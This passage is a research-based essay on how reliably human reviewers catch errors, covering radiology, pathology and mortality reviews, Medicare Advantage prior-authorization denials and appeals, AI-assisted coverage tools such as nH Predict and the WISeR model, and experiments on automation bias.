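A radiologist can look straight at something and not notice it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. It faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report seeing it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

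Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task. A doctor who is able to recognize a finding can therefore still miss it while looking for something else.

The gorilla experiment doesn't measure how often this happens to patients. The gorilla was irrelevant to the radiologists' work, and it was dark while the nodules were bright. People tend to overlook things that don't resemble what they are searching for. Hults, Ding and colleagues reviewed 14 articles on medical tasks in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) and concluded that most did not clearly show that inattentional blindness caused the errors. In many of the studies, the participants may have half expected the object, or it was somewhat relevant to their task, so they could have been dividing their attention instead.

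Hults and colleagues also describe evidence that is closer to clinical work. In one study, neuroradiologists doing routine readings of MRI scans from 60 patients who were known to have lesions missed lesions in 21 of them. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. In another study, only about a quarter of the reports on CT scans taken for other reasons mentioned the patient's extra rib. An extra rib is usually harmless, so radiologists may have seen it and not bothered to report it. The MRI result is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that how often radiologists miss something on a scan can depend heavily on what they are looking for.

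When people review a machine's output, that output often determines what they look for. A doctor who receives a CT scan with a possible bleed marked on it will probably check whether it is a bleed, and may miss a fracture that the program was not designed to find.

Hults and colleagues report that standard tests of attention and memory predict how well people perform when they know what might appear, but hardly predict who will spot something unexpected. Hospitals therefore can't rely on these tests to pick reviewers who will notice such findings. Training may help by teaching people to expect more kinds of findings. Hults and colleagues also suggest a further review by someone with a different task in mind.

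### Tissue slides

In the breast biopsy study by Elmore and colleagues, pathologists agreed with the expert panel in 75.3% of readings overall, but agreement varied widely between diagnoses. Each of the 115 pathologists read 60 biopsies, giving 6,900 readings. The diagnoses range from benign tissue through atypia and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, to invasive cancer. The last column of the table shows how often the panel's three members, reading alone before they discussed the cases, had chosen the diagnosis that the panel later settled on.

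| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Read as more serious | Read as less serious | Panel members agreed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

Pathologists are good at recognizing invasive cancer. In 663 readings of invasive tumours, they diagnosed DCIS 23 times and a benign condition only three times. If a program had wrongly called an invasive cancer benign, almost any of these pathologists could have corrected it.

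In cases of atypia, a reviewer working alone would have matched the panel about half the time. A woman whose atypia is misread as DCIS may have surgery, radiation or hormone treatment she doesn't need. If it is misread as benign, she may not get the extra monitoring she needs because of her higher risk of cancer.

It is less clear how far these readings should count as errors. The panel members were internationally recognized specialists, yet they all agreed at first on only 75% of the cases. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better than the participants' did. When they replaced the panel's diagnosis with the participants' most common one in the 17 cases where the panel had been divided and most participants had disagreed with its verdict, the results hardly changed. The overall figure therefore doesn't depend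 on a few disputed diagnoses, though the panel's 80% on atypia suggests that no pathologist could have come near 100%.

Unlike in normal practice, the pathologists also saw only one slide per case and could not order further stains or ask a colleague.

Studies of slides from patient care give lower but still appreciable rates. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* cites a College of American Pathologists review of 116 studies. In the median study, a second pathologist disagreed with the first report in 18.3% of cases, and seriously disagreed in 5.9%. The reviewers found 81 different definitions of a serious discrepancy, so the 5.9% is a median of rates that aren't quite comparable.

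The same article describes two studies of prostate biopsies that show how much the error rate depends on what counts as an error. In the first, a second look at 4,192 samples changed the diagnostic category of 146, or 3.5%. In 22 of these, the pathologist had reported benign tissue and the reviewers found cancer. In the second, researchers found 87 errors among 3,251 patients, a rate of 2.7%, but judged that only 15 of the errors would have led to a definite change in care, a rate of 0.5%.

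### Records of deaths and injuries

Some reviewers read a patient's file to judge whether other doctors acted properly, much as an insurance physician does with a request for coverage. In the best-known test of how reliably people can do this, Hayward and Hofer (2001) studied deaths at seven US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Fourteen trained internists carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths, with several physicians judging many of the same files.

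The internists rated almost a quarter of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But one reviewer's rating of a death was a poor guide to another's. The reliability of the ratings was only 0.34 for two reviewers, on a scale where 1 means that they rank the cases identically.

Disagreement among reviewers can inflate the count of preventable deaths. Suppose nine physicians think a patient had a 2% chance of surviving with better care, and a tenth thinks the chance was 70%. If the tenth is the only reviewer, the hospital records a preventable death. If all ten review the file, their average is just under 9%, and the hospital doesn't record one. Using the same reviews that produced the 6% figure, Hayward and Hofer adjusted for this effect and considered how long the patients would have lived. They estimated that optimal care would have given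 0.5% of those who died another three months or more in good cognitive health.

In a later meta-analysis, Rodwin and colleagues (2020) estimated that reviewers judged about 3% of hospital deaths preventable. Averaging many studies makes the estimate more stable, but it doesn't make one physician's judgment of one file more reliable or remove a bias that the reviewers share. In studies of deaths, the reviewers all know how the case ended, and the 1991 anaesthesia experiment showed that this knowledge makes them harsher.

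Estimates of the harm from diagnostic errors face the same difficulty. Spitzer and colleagues cite an estimate that these errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people in the US each year. Such an estimate depends on judging both that a diagnosis was wrong and that the right one would have spared the patient, and Hayward and Hofer's reviewers could not agree on judgments of the second kind. The harm is certainly large, but such an estimate doesn't show whether the next doctor to look at the file would have prevented it.

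We can say roughly how often a reviewer would catch a given error in scans and slides, but we mostly can't for judgements about whether care was appropriate. Reviewers disagree on those judgements, which suggests that their chance of catching an error varies a good deal.

### What makes errors more or less likely

In the biopsy study, agreement with the panel depended most on how ambiguous the case was. Pathologists matched the panel in 81% of readings when they rated the biopsy easy and 62% when they rated it difficult. They matched it in 82% of readings when they did not want a second opinion and 63% when they did.

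Pathologists can partly tell when they are likely to be wrong, so a hospital could seek second opinions on the cases they doubt. But this would miss many errors, because the pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study saw no need for a second opinion in most cases. I calculate from the study's figures that those cases included about 800 of the 1,706 readings that differed from the panel, or 47%.

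Experience matters less than one might expect. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week agreed with the panel 72% of the time, and those who read 20 or more agreed 80% of the time. Huhtanen and colleagues found no significant difference between specialists and residents reading X-rays of bones and joints. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a small pilot study, radiologists with up to ten years' experience found 72% of the cancers and trainees found 53%. In the same study, readers with more than 100 cases a week wrongly flagged more healthy women than those with 20 or fewer. The study's confidence intervals are wide, so neither result is strong evidence alone. Still, requiring a licensed or experienced reviewer seems to improve accuracy modestly on hard cases and very little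 on easy ones.

In experiments, fatigue lowers accuracy measurably but moderately. Krupinski and colleagues (2010) had 40 radiologists and residents look for fractures before and after a day's work. Their accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. The residents' night reports are less informative about fatigue because we don't know how the same residents would have done by day. Their rate of serious discrepancies was close to that of the other trainees, so there is no sign of a large effect.

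Haste appears to do more damage. In a small pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015), radiologists' error rate rose from 10% to about 27% when they read CT scans about twice as fast as usual. The study had only five radiologists, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Extra time helps a reviewer find what a quick look would miss, but it doesn't settle where an ill-defined category begins. Pathologists in the biopsy study could take as long as they liked and still matched the panel on fewer than half of the atypia readings.

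### Difficult test sets and ordinary work

Defenders of clinicians object that studies exaggerate everyday error because researchers fill them with difficult cases. Researchers do this because a test set with many cancers can assess a reader in an afternoon. *Look how far we have come* explains that cancers are so rare in screening that an audit may need several years to judge a single reader. At the US rate of between six and seven cancers per 1,000 scans, a radiologist who reads 1,000 mammograms sees about seven cancers, so one more miss raises the measured miss rate by about 14 percentage points.

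Pathologists' measured error rates vary widely with how researchers choose the cases. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* summarizes a review in which Segnan and colleagues grouped breast pathology studies by sampling method. Pathologists misread between 0% and 3.2% of benign lesions as ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) when the cases were consecutive, random or drawn in set proportions. The figure was as high as 9.6% when researchers had added difficult cases, and it reached 34.5% in studies made up only of cases sent for a second opinion.

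The biopsy study is open to the objection. Atypia made up 30% of its cases but makes up only 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. Suppose that an ordinary caseload is 60% benign, 7% atypia, 8% DCIS and 25% invasive cancer. If the pathologists kept the same agreement rate within each category, overall agreement would be

0.60 × 87% + 0.07 × 48% + 0.08 × 84% + 0.25 × 96% ≈ 86%

instead of 75%. The true figure is probably higher still, because the researchers also included extra biopsies from women with dense breasts, on which pathologists agreed slightly less. Three-quarters of the participants who answered a question about it said that they often or always saw cases like these in their own work, but this does not mean that they saw them in the same proportions.

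The quiz cases, the lung scans with the gorilla and the pilot study of mammograms may also not reflect error rates in routine practice. The same is true of Hayward and Hofer's review, which deliberately included more deaths of the kinds that earlier reviewers had found preventable. The US mammography figures, including the miss rate of one in eight for breast cancer, do come from routine screening and are based on later cancer diagnoses. The residents' night reports also come from routine work, but they lack an independent reference standard.

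Results from the harder test sets also matter when judging a human in the loop. If software approves or clears the simple cases and passes the rest to a clinician, as some insurers' systems reportedly do, the clinician's daily work will resemble an enriched test set. A pathologist who agrees with the experts on 86% of ordinary biopsies could then be reviewing mostly atypia, on which agreement is 48%.

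## How often insurance reviewers decide wrongly, and under what conditions

An insurer's physician who decides whether a patient needs a scan makes a judgment much like those on which Hayward and Hofer's internists often disagreed. But insurers have written coverage rules, so an outsider can check a denial against them. Federal investigators checked a week of denials by large Medicare Advantage insurers and found that about one in eight prior authorization denials were for care that Medicare's rules covered. There is much less evidence about wrongful approvals.

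### One week of denials

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) audits the department's programmes. Its 2022 report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, covers denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued between June 1 and June 7, 2019. Together these insurers had nearly 80% of the programme's enrollees.

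The investigators randomly selected 500 of about 283,000 denials: 250 refusals of prior authorization and 250 refusals to pay for care already given. They dropped 70 unsuitable cases, such as duplicate bills and requests for extras that traditional Medicare doesn't cover. That left 247 refusals of prior authorization and 183 refusals to pay.

Medical coding and billing specialists compared each denial with the rule the insurer had cited. 162 cases also depended on whether the patient needed the service, so a physician in a suitable specialty read the medical records. The physician could settle the case alone if they thought the service was unnecessary. If they thought it was necessary, a panel of three physicians had to agree, and a coding specialist then checked that the request met Medicare's other requirements.

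The investigators weighted the results to estimate totals for all 15 insurers that week:

| | Prior authorization | Payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eligible denials | 12,273 | 160,378 |
| Denials of requests that met the rules | 1,631 (13.3%) | 28,949 (18.1%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Wrongful denials reversed within three months | 343 (21%) | 10,140 (35%) |

Three months later, the insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrongful refusals of prior authorization. Most of the reversals followed an appeal. In the sample, the insurers reversed every wrongful refusal that a patient or doctor had appealed, but most patients and doctors did not appeal.

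The method favours the insurers, because one physician could uphold a denial but it took three to reject it. The reviewers could also see the insurer's reasons, so their review was not blind. They depended on the records the insurers sent, and could not tell whether anything was missing. Even so, this is much better evidence than a count of complaints, because the investigators chose the cases at random and included the many denials nobody had contested.

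The 13% is a share of denials, and insurers approve most requests. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 5% of requests for prior authorization. If 13.3% of those denials were wrong, the insurers wrongly refused 0.05 × 0.133, or about 0.7%, of all requests. This is close to a false alarm rate as defined earlier. It is lower than the 8% to 10% of healthy women whom radiologists call back after a mammogram, but those women get another test, while a patient whose insurer refuses a scan may get none. The HHS Office of Inspector General calculated that if every week of 2019 had been like the first week of June, these insurers would have wrongly refused almost 85,000 requests that year.

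### Why the reviewers were wrong

Many of the wrongful refusals of prior authorization came from reviewers who followed the insurer's instructions. One insurer's medical director refused an MRI for a 91-year-old with worsening back pain that ran down the leg, because the patient had not first completed six weeks of treatment. Medicare's rule for MRIs has no such requirement. The three physicians concluded that the patient needed the scan, based on age, diagnosis and an earlier X-ray. Another insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who could not walk safely with only a cane, because the patient had received a cane within the past five years.

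A more careful reviewer using the same criteria would probably have refused the walker again, because the fault lay in the criteria or in the reviewer's lack of freedom to depart from them. The insurers may not have broken the rules. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told the investigators that insurers could add their own criteria if these were based on evidence and did not contradict Medicare's, but it had not explained what would count as a contradiction. The 13% therefore measures how often insurers refused care that traditional Medicare would probably have covered, and some of those refusals may have been permissible.

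Other refusals came from requests for documents that the reviewer did not need or already had. One insurer refused Botox for a patient with incontinence, saying it lacked information about earlier use of the drug, although the original request included those records.

Most of the wrongful payment denials in the sample came from human error in handling the claim or from faulty programming. In one case, a reviewer refused to pay for radiation treatment of a pancreatic tumour after missing the authorization in the file. In another, a reviewer denied payment because they didn't know the rule for nursing facilities within the insurer's network.

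A software fault at a third insurer matched a physical therapist's claim to the wrong taxpayer number, so the therapist appeared to be out of network. The program should have sent such claims to a person, but an error in its settings prevented this. The insurer found the fault only after the investigators asked about the claim, and said the fault might have affected 163 other claims.

The HHS Office of Inspector General notes that these clerical and programming errors were unrelated to reviews of medical necessity. The 18% figure therefore mainly measures claims processing and is not an error rate for physicians. The 13% figure better reflects clinical review, though it also includes some denials based only on administrative rules.

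For coverage from 2024 onward, a federal rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where these are fully established. The HHS Office of Inspector General also reports that CMS implemented all three of its recommendations, including clearer guidance on insurers' own criteria, between September 2023 and July 2025. The share of wrongful denials may therefore have fallen since 2019, but only another random sample could confirm this. CMS examines a sample of denials in its annual audits of insurers, but at the time of the 2022 report it did not use the audits to calculate how often denials were inappropriate.

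### What appeals can and can't reveal

The figures on appeals are more recent and cover far more decisions. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year in whole or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials in whole or in part. The share of all denials that insurers reversed on appeal was therefore

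0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093

or about 9%. That is roughly 380,000 denials.

The 81% overturn rate covers only denials that someone appealed, so it is not the error rate for all denials, though people often treat it as one. Doctors are more likely to appeal when the case is strong, the treatment is expensive or the insurer often reverses its denials. Of every 1,000 denials in 2024, patients or doctors appealed 115, and insurers overturned 93 of these and upheld 22. If those appeals were decided correctly, the reviewers' error rate could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 unappealed denials were correct, to 97.8%, if all of them were wrong.

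The true error rate could be below 9%. KFF points out that a reversal may mean the first request lacked a document the insurer needed. If this explained half of the 93 reversals, the first reviewer would have misjudged the available evidence in only about 46 of them, and the minimum would be under 5%. An insurer may also pay for a borderline service because continuing the dispute would cost more.

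A first denial may have been wrong even if the insurer reversed it after receiving new documents on appeal. In one case from the inspector general's sample, an insurer refused a CT scan of the chest and pelvis for a patient with endometrial cancer. It approved the scan five weeks later, after the patient's doctor appealed and sent more information. The physician panel found that the original request had already contained enough to show the patient needed the scan.

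The 9% and the inspector general's 13% measure different things, so neither confirms the other. In the 2019 sample, only 2.8% of prior authorization refusals were both wrong under Medicare's rules and reversed within three months.

The 9% depends heavily on people's willingness to appeal. Between 2014 and 2016, Medicare Advantage enrollees appealed only 1% of denials, and the plans overturned 75% of those, according to an inspector general's report cited by The Commonwealth Fund. Insurers therefore reversed about 0.75% of all denials. The share in 2024 was about 12 times higher, though the overturn rate had hardly changed. The comparison is loose because the older figures include refusals to pay, but a rise in appeals explains the difference better than a 12-fold rise in reviewers' errors.

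The misreading still appears in policy debates. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) describes the older finding as 75% of denied requests being overturned on appeal, although the 75% was a share of appeals. It uses the same wording for a newer inspector general's report, which it cites as finding 95% for care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation. If this is the same mistake, the 95% is also a share of appeals. That would still be striking, because insurers would have reversed nearly all the denials that were appealed for these services.

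Reported overturn rates for 2025 are lower. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected figures that the largest insurers had to publish for the first time. These insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance.

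The fall from 81% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may not reflect a real change. The new figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, and KFF weighted it by their enrolment. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals or the reasons for their decisions, so no one can repeat the calculation for 2024.

Overturn rates also differ widely between insurers. In 2024, Centene overturned 95.5% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and Kaiser overturned 51%. A high rate could mean that the first reviewers are careless, that the appeals staff are generous, or that the insurer often denies requests with missing paperwork and approves them when the paperwork arrives. An insurer could lower its rate by rejecting more appeals, which would make its first reviewers look better without improving any decisions.

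### The claim of a 90% error rate

The best-known error rate in this field is the 90% alleged for nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group company, used it in managing the care of Medicare Advantage patients. Families of patients made the allegation in a class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, basing the figure on the share of contested denials that the insurer or administrative law judges reversed.

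The same complaint alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, and the 0.2% applies to denials, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. The other 9,980 could be right or wrong. The figures therefore establish neither that the program was wrong 90% of the time nor that it was accurate, and so few appeals would help hide its mistakes.

It is also hard to blame the program for the reversals, because nH Predict only estimates the length of a patient's stay, and the insurer's staff decide whether to stop paying. A reversal shows that someone later disagreed with the staff's decision. To measure the program's own error, an investigator would have to compare its estimates with how long a random group of patients needed care, as judged by physicians who had not seen the estimates.

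### Reviewers from outside the insurer

An outside reviewer should have less reason than the insurer's own staff to protect the company's earlier decision or its budget. Medicare Advantage insurers must send every denial they uphold on appeal to an independent review entity. Medicaid managed care and the federal Marketplace have no such automatic medical review. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look more closely at the first appeal. KFF notes that this may help explain their higher overturn rate. The explanation is plausible, but the three markets also differ in patients, services and rules.

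In California, patients can ask the state's managed care regulator for an independent medical review. In recent years, the regulator has reported that roughly 70% of patients who did so received the service they wanted. This figure includes cases in which the insurer reversed its denial before the outside doctor ruled, so it is not the rate at which outside doctors overturned denials. Like other appeal figures, it covers only patients who chose to contest a denial, and this group is even more selective because they have usually gone through the insurer's own appeal first.

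Appeals succeeded much less often in traditional Medicare than in Medicare Advantage. According to KFF, people in traditional Medicare appealed 6.4% of prior authorization denials in 2022, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. Success rates ranged from 22.2% for certain hospital outpatient procedures to 63.9% for medical equipment and supplies. The difference from Medicare Advantage could come from better first decisions, stricter appeals or the short list of services that need prior authorization in traditional Medicare. A random sample like the inspector general's could help distinguish these explanations.

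### Whether reviewers have time to read the file

Even competent reviewers can't find errors in files they don't have time to open. In March 2023, ProPublica reported, based on internal company documents, that doctors at Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PXDX compared the test or procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and the doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. Former employees said the doctors did this without opening the patients' files.

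At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Even three minutes each would have taken 15,000 hours. With an average this low, it's hard to see how anyone read the medical records, although we can't tell from it how many of the denials were wrong. If the doctors simply signed whatever the program produced, their miss rate was 100% and their false alarm rate was zero, so the final error rate was the same as the program's.

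Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was a simple code-matching tool that used no AI and sped up payment for routine tests. It also said that the review took place after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care. A patient could still face a bill, however, and Cigna's response doesn't show what the doctor's signature added. In a class action in California, patients allege that Cigna failed to give their claims the individual review it owed them. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed part of the case and allowed part to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

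Other insurers' reviewers may spend much longer, but the published figures don't show whether they do. KFF reports a median response time of about one day for non-urgent requests in all three markets, but that includes time spent waiting. A request that waits 23 hours in a queue and gets one minute of attention has nearly the same response time as one that waits just as long and then gets an hour of a physician's attention. The median also covers approvals, many of which may need little or no human work. To judge how well reviewers can check denials, we would need to know how many minutes they spend on each one and what share of the files they open.

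In their 2026 study of insurers and AI, Mello and colleagues call this kind of weak review a "toothless human-in-the-loop". They report growing concern that reviews of denials are not thorough enough. Some insurance staff who work on claims lack clinical training and face extreme time pressure, and may not know enough about AI to notice when it has invented something. Mello and colleagues acknowledge that concrete evidence of how well these programs work is scarce, so their warning about weak review is based on reasoning rather than a measured error rate.

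### Whether they have the evidence and the authority

Even a reviewer with enough time may see only what a program has selected, and the patient's file may lack the most important facts. Mello and colleagues point out that electronic records often contain little information about a patient's support outside the clinic, such as whether someone at home can help with washing or climbing stairs. A program could therefore recommend sending home a frail patient who has no such help, and a physician reading the same record could not detect the mistake.

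An insurer that trains a program on its past decisions trains it to treat past denials as correct, including any that were wrong. In KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, Mello said AI could replicate "a bad human system" in this way. A reviewer who learned their criteria from the colleagues whose decisions trained the program will tend to find its mistakes reasonable.

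The naviHealth case concerns the authority of staff to depart from the projections of nH Predict. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews, that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the projected length. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. An earlier target had allowed 3%. Former employees said that staff who departed from the projections risked discipline or dismissal.

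UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict was not used to make coverage decisions. It described the program as a guide that helps staff tell families and providers what care a patient might need, and said that those decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Both accounts could be partly true, because a physician could base every final denial on Medicare's criteria while the staff who prepared the cases felt strong pressure to match the program's projection.

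In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the families' claims but let them proceed with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. He was deciding only whether the case could go forward, so he did not rule on whether the program had a 90% error rate or whether staff had followed it against their judgement.

The inspector general's case of the 91-year-old patient shows that a reviewer can lack authority even when no AI is involved. We don't know whether the medical director personally thought the MRI was unnecessary. If company policy required six weeks of treatment first, a director who disagreed might still have refused the MRI. Insurers have a financial reason to write strict policies, because Medicare Advantage pays them a fixed amount for each patient and they keep what they don't spend on care.

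### Medicare's own trial

The federal WISeR Model, which began in January 2026, gives private technology companies a share of what Medicare saves when they deny requests. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial, and that CMS reduces the pay of companies that score poorly on quality. According to CMS, a company earns nothing for a denial that is overturned on resubmission or appeal. Companies therefore have much less reason to avoid wrongful denials that patients and doctors will accept than denials that someone will contest.

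The first figures come from Texas, where about 62% of requests were approved initially and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. These figures imply that physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests they reviewed, or 58%. One would not expect so many approvals from reviewers who merely signed off on the initial result.

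But we can't calculate a miss rate from it. The physicians may have corrected many of the software's mistakes, or they may have received better records than the software had. Some of the 22 approvals could be wrong, as could some of the 16 remaining refusals. Still, the physician's review in Texas made a large difference to the outcome, whereas at Cigna, if ProPublica's account is right, it made almost none.

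Innovaccer, the company handling the requests in Ohio, told the state medical association that it had logged 45,000 cases since May 2026 and was approving about 80%. It had dismissed about 22%, for reasons such as the service not being part of the programme, and was waiting for records on another 15%. These percentages add up to more than 100, so the 80% presumably refers only to cases it had decided.

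A refusal rate of 16% to 20% would be high for Medicare Advantage, where the rate was 7.7% in 2024, but a little low for traditional Medicare, where CMS refused 22.9% of requests for its older, short list of services that year. A fairly high rate could be appropriate for WISeR, because CMS chose services that it considered vulnerable to fraud and waste.

The WISeR programme has already reduced use of the services it covers. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the WISeR states, epidural steroid injections, given for back pain, fell by 15.0% from their earlier level, after allowing for the change elsewhere. The other services in the programme fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior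 auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in the use of services that did not need prior authorization, which makes prior authorization the likely cause of the reductions.

Neprash said that the study can't yet show whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. A drop in injections also includes injections that doctors never requested because the paperwork was too much trouble. No reviewer decided those cases, so they wouldn't appear in a denial rate or an overturn rate.

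Some of the harm came from administrative failures. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of more than 800 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had obtained by suing the government. The records include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies during the first three months. Hanson reports that 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter in early February, some for 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three. In Arizona, CMS learned that the company had sent no decision letters.

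CMS also told Virtix Health, which handles requests in Washington state, that its denials showed patterns that "raise questions" about whether it was following the programme's guidance. This concerns clinical review more directly, but the letters don't show that any particular denial was wrong. The companies in New Jersey and Arizona mainly blamed a rushed start for their difficulties, and the Arizona company, Zyter, said its problems had not affected clinical review. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks.

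EFF argues that a human in the loop is "probably not enough" unless reviewers have the time to evaluate requests and the authority to override the AI. The records so far are not enough to test this. When Think Global Health asked the companies about denials, those in Oklahoma and Texas referred it to CMS, which had not published comprehensive data by June 2026, according to the Office of Rep. DelBene. An independent panel could estimate how often reviewers wrongly deny and wrongly approve requests if it had a random sample of WISeR decisions that included approvals. If reviewers' time on each file were also recorded, the panel could check whether faster decisions were more often wrong.

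### Approvals that should have been refusals

A reviewer can also approve a service that the patient doesn't need or that the rules don't cover. Patients and doctors have no reason to appeal an approval, so appeals don't expose these errors. The inspector general's sample doesn't either, because it included only denials. As a result, there is almost no data on how often private insurers' reviewers wrongly approve services.

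Each year, CMS estimates how much traditional Medicare pays improperly. It takes a random sample of claims, asks the hospitals and doctors for the medical records, and has reviewers compare them with the coverage, coding and billing rules. For the 2024 fiscal year, it estimated that 7.66% of the money paid, or $31.7 billion, was improper. Insufficient documentation is the largest cause, and a patient whose doctor forgot to sign an order may still have needed the treatment, so the figure doesn't measure unnecessary care or dishonesty by providers.

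Medicare pays most claims without anyone reading the medical record, so the 7.66% figure also doesn't measure how often human reviewers miss improper claims. We can't compare it directly with the inspector general's 13% either, because the first is a share of money paid and the second is a share of requests denied.

When a patient needed the care but the paperwork is missing, a payment still counts as improper, and a denial can still count as correct. Missing paperwork therefore raises the count of improper payments and can lower the count of wrongful denials. Anyone who excuses a denial because the file was incomplete should be equally cautious about calling a payment wasteful on the same grounds. If payments and denials were judged by the patient's medical need, there would probably be fewer wrongful payments and fewer justified denials.

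Some payments are wrongful, and people do stop them by checking first. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that the inspector general warned that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which are used on chronic wounds, had risen nearly 700% in two years and raised major concerns about fraud. An earlier trial of prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips saved Medicare about $650 million over four years. KFF reports that CMS extended the trial nationwide in 2020 after it met the condition of saving money while maintaining quality of care and access to it.

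In principle, a reviewer who is quick to deny makes fewer wrongful payments and more wrongful denials. Appeals lead the insurer to revisit only denials, so the insurer would have to check a random sample of approvals to learn how many were wrong.

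## How a machine's advice changes the reviewer's judgement

A doctor who could find an error alone may miss it after seeing a program's answer. In most of the experiments described here, doctors were more accurate overall with a program's advice, because the advice was usually right. When it was wrong, they were often wrong too, and some abandoned a correct answer.

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer can follow wrong advice, for example by reporting a bleed that a program has wrongly marked on a CT scan, or fail to act when the program flags nothing. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors working with AI, Sánchez (2026) traces the idea to studies of aviation.

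A hard case can lead a doctor and a program to the same wrong answer even if the doctor isn't following the program. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separated the program's influence from this kind of agreement by randomising whether doctors saw its diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the program produced diagnoses in all of them. When the program's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations if the doctor could see it and 39% if it was hidden, after statistical adjustment.

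The advice can account for about 17 points of the 56%, and even that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). One author also works for the company that makes the program. Still, the comparison is the right one, because to measure automation bias we need to know how the reviewer would have judged the same cases without the advice. Anyone who looked only at the visible suggestions would have blamed the program for all of the 56%.

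### Following wrong advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

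The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may exist because the right suggestions helped. The product was also imaginary, its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of programs in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can follow a wrong suggestion, but it doesn't measure how often they do so at work.

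People may treat a colleague's advice much as they treat a machine's. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy to a similar extent in both groups.

Hospitals often propose training as a remedy. In a randomized trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a large language model's suggestions whenever they wished. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions. For the other group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

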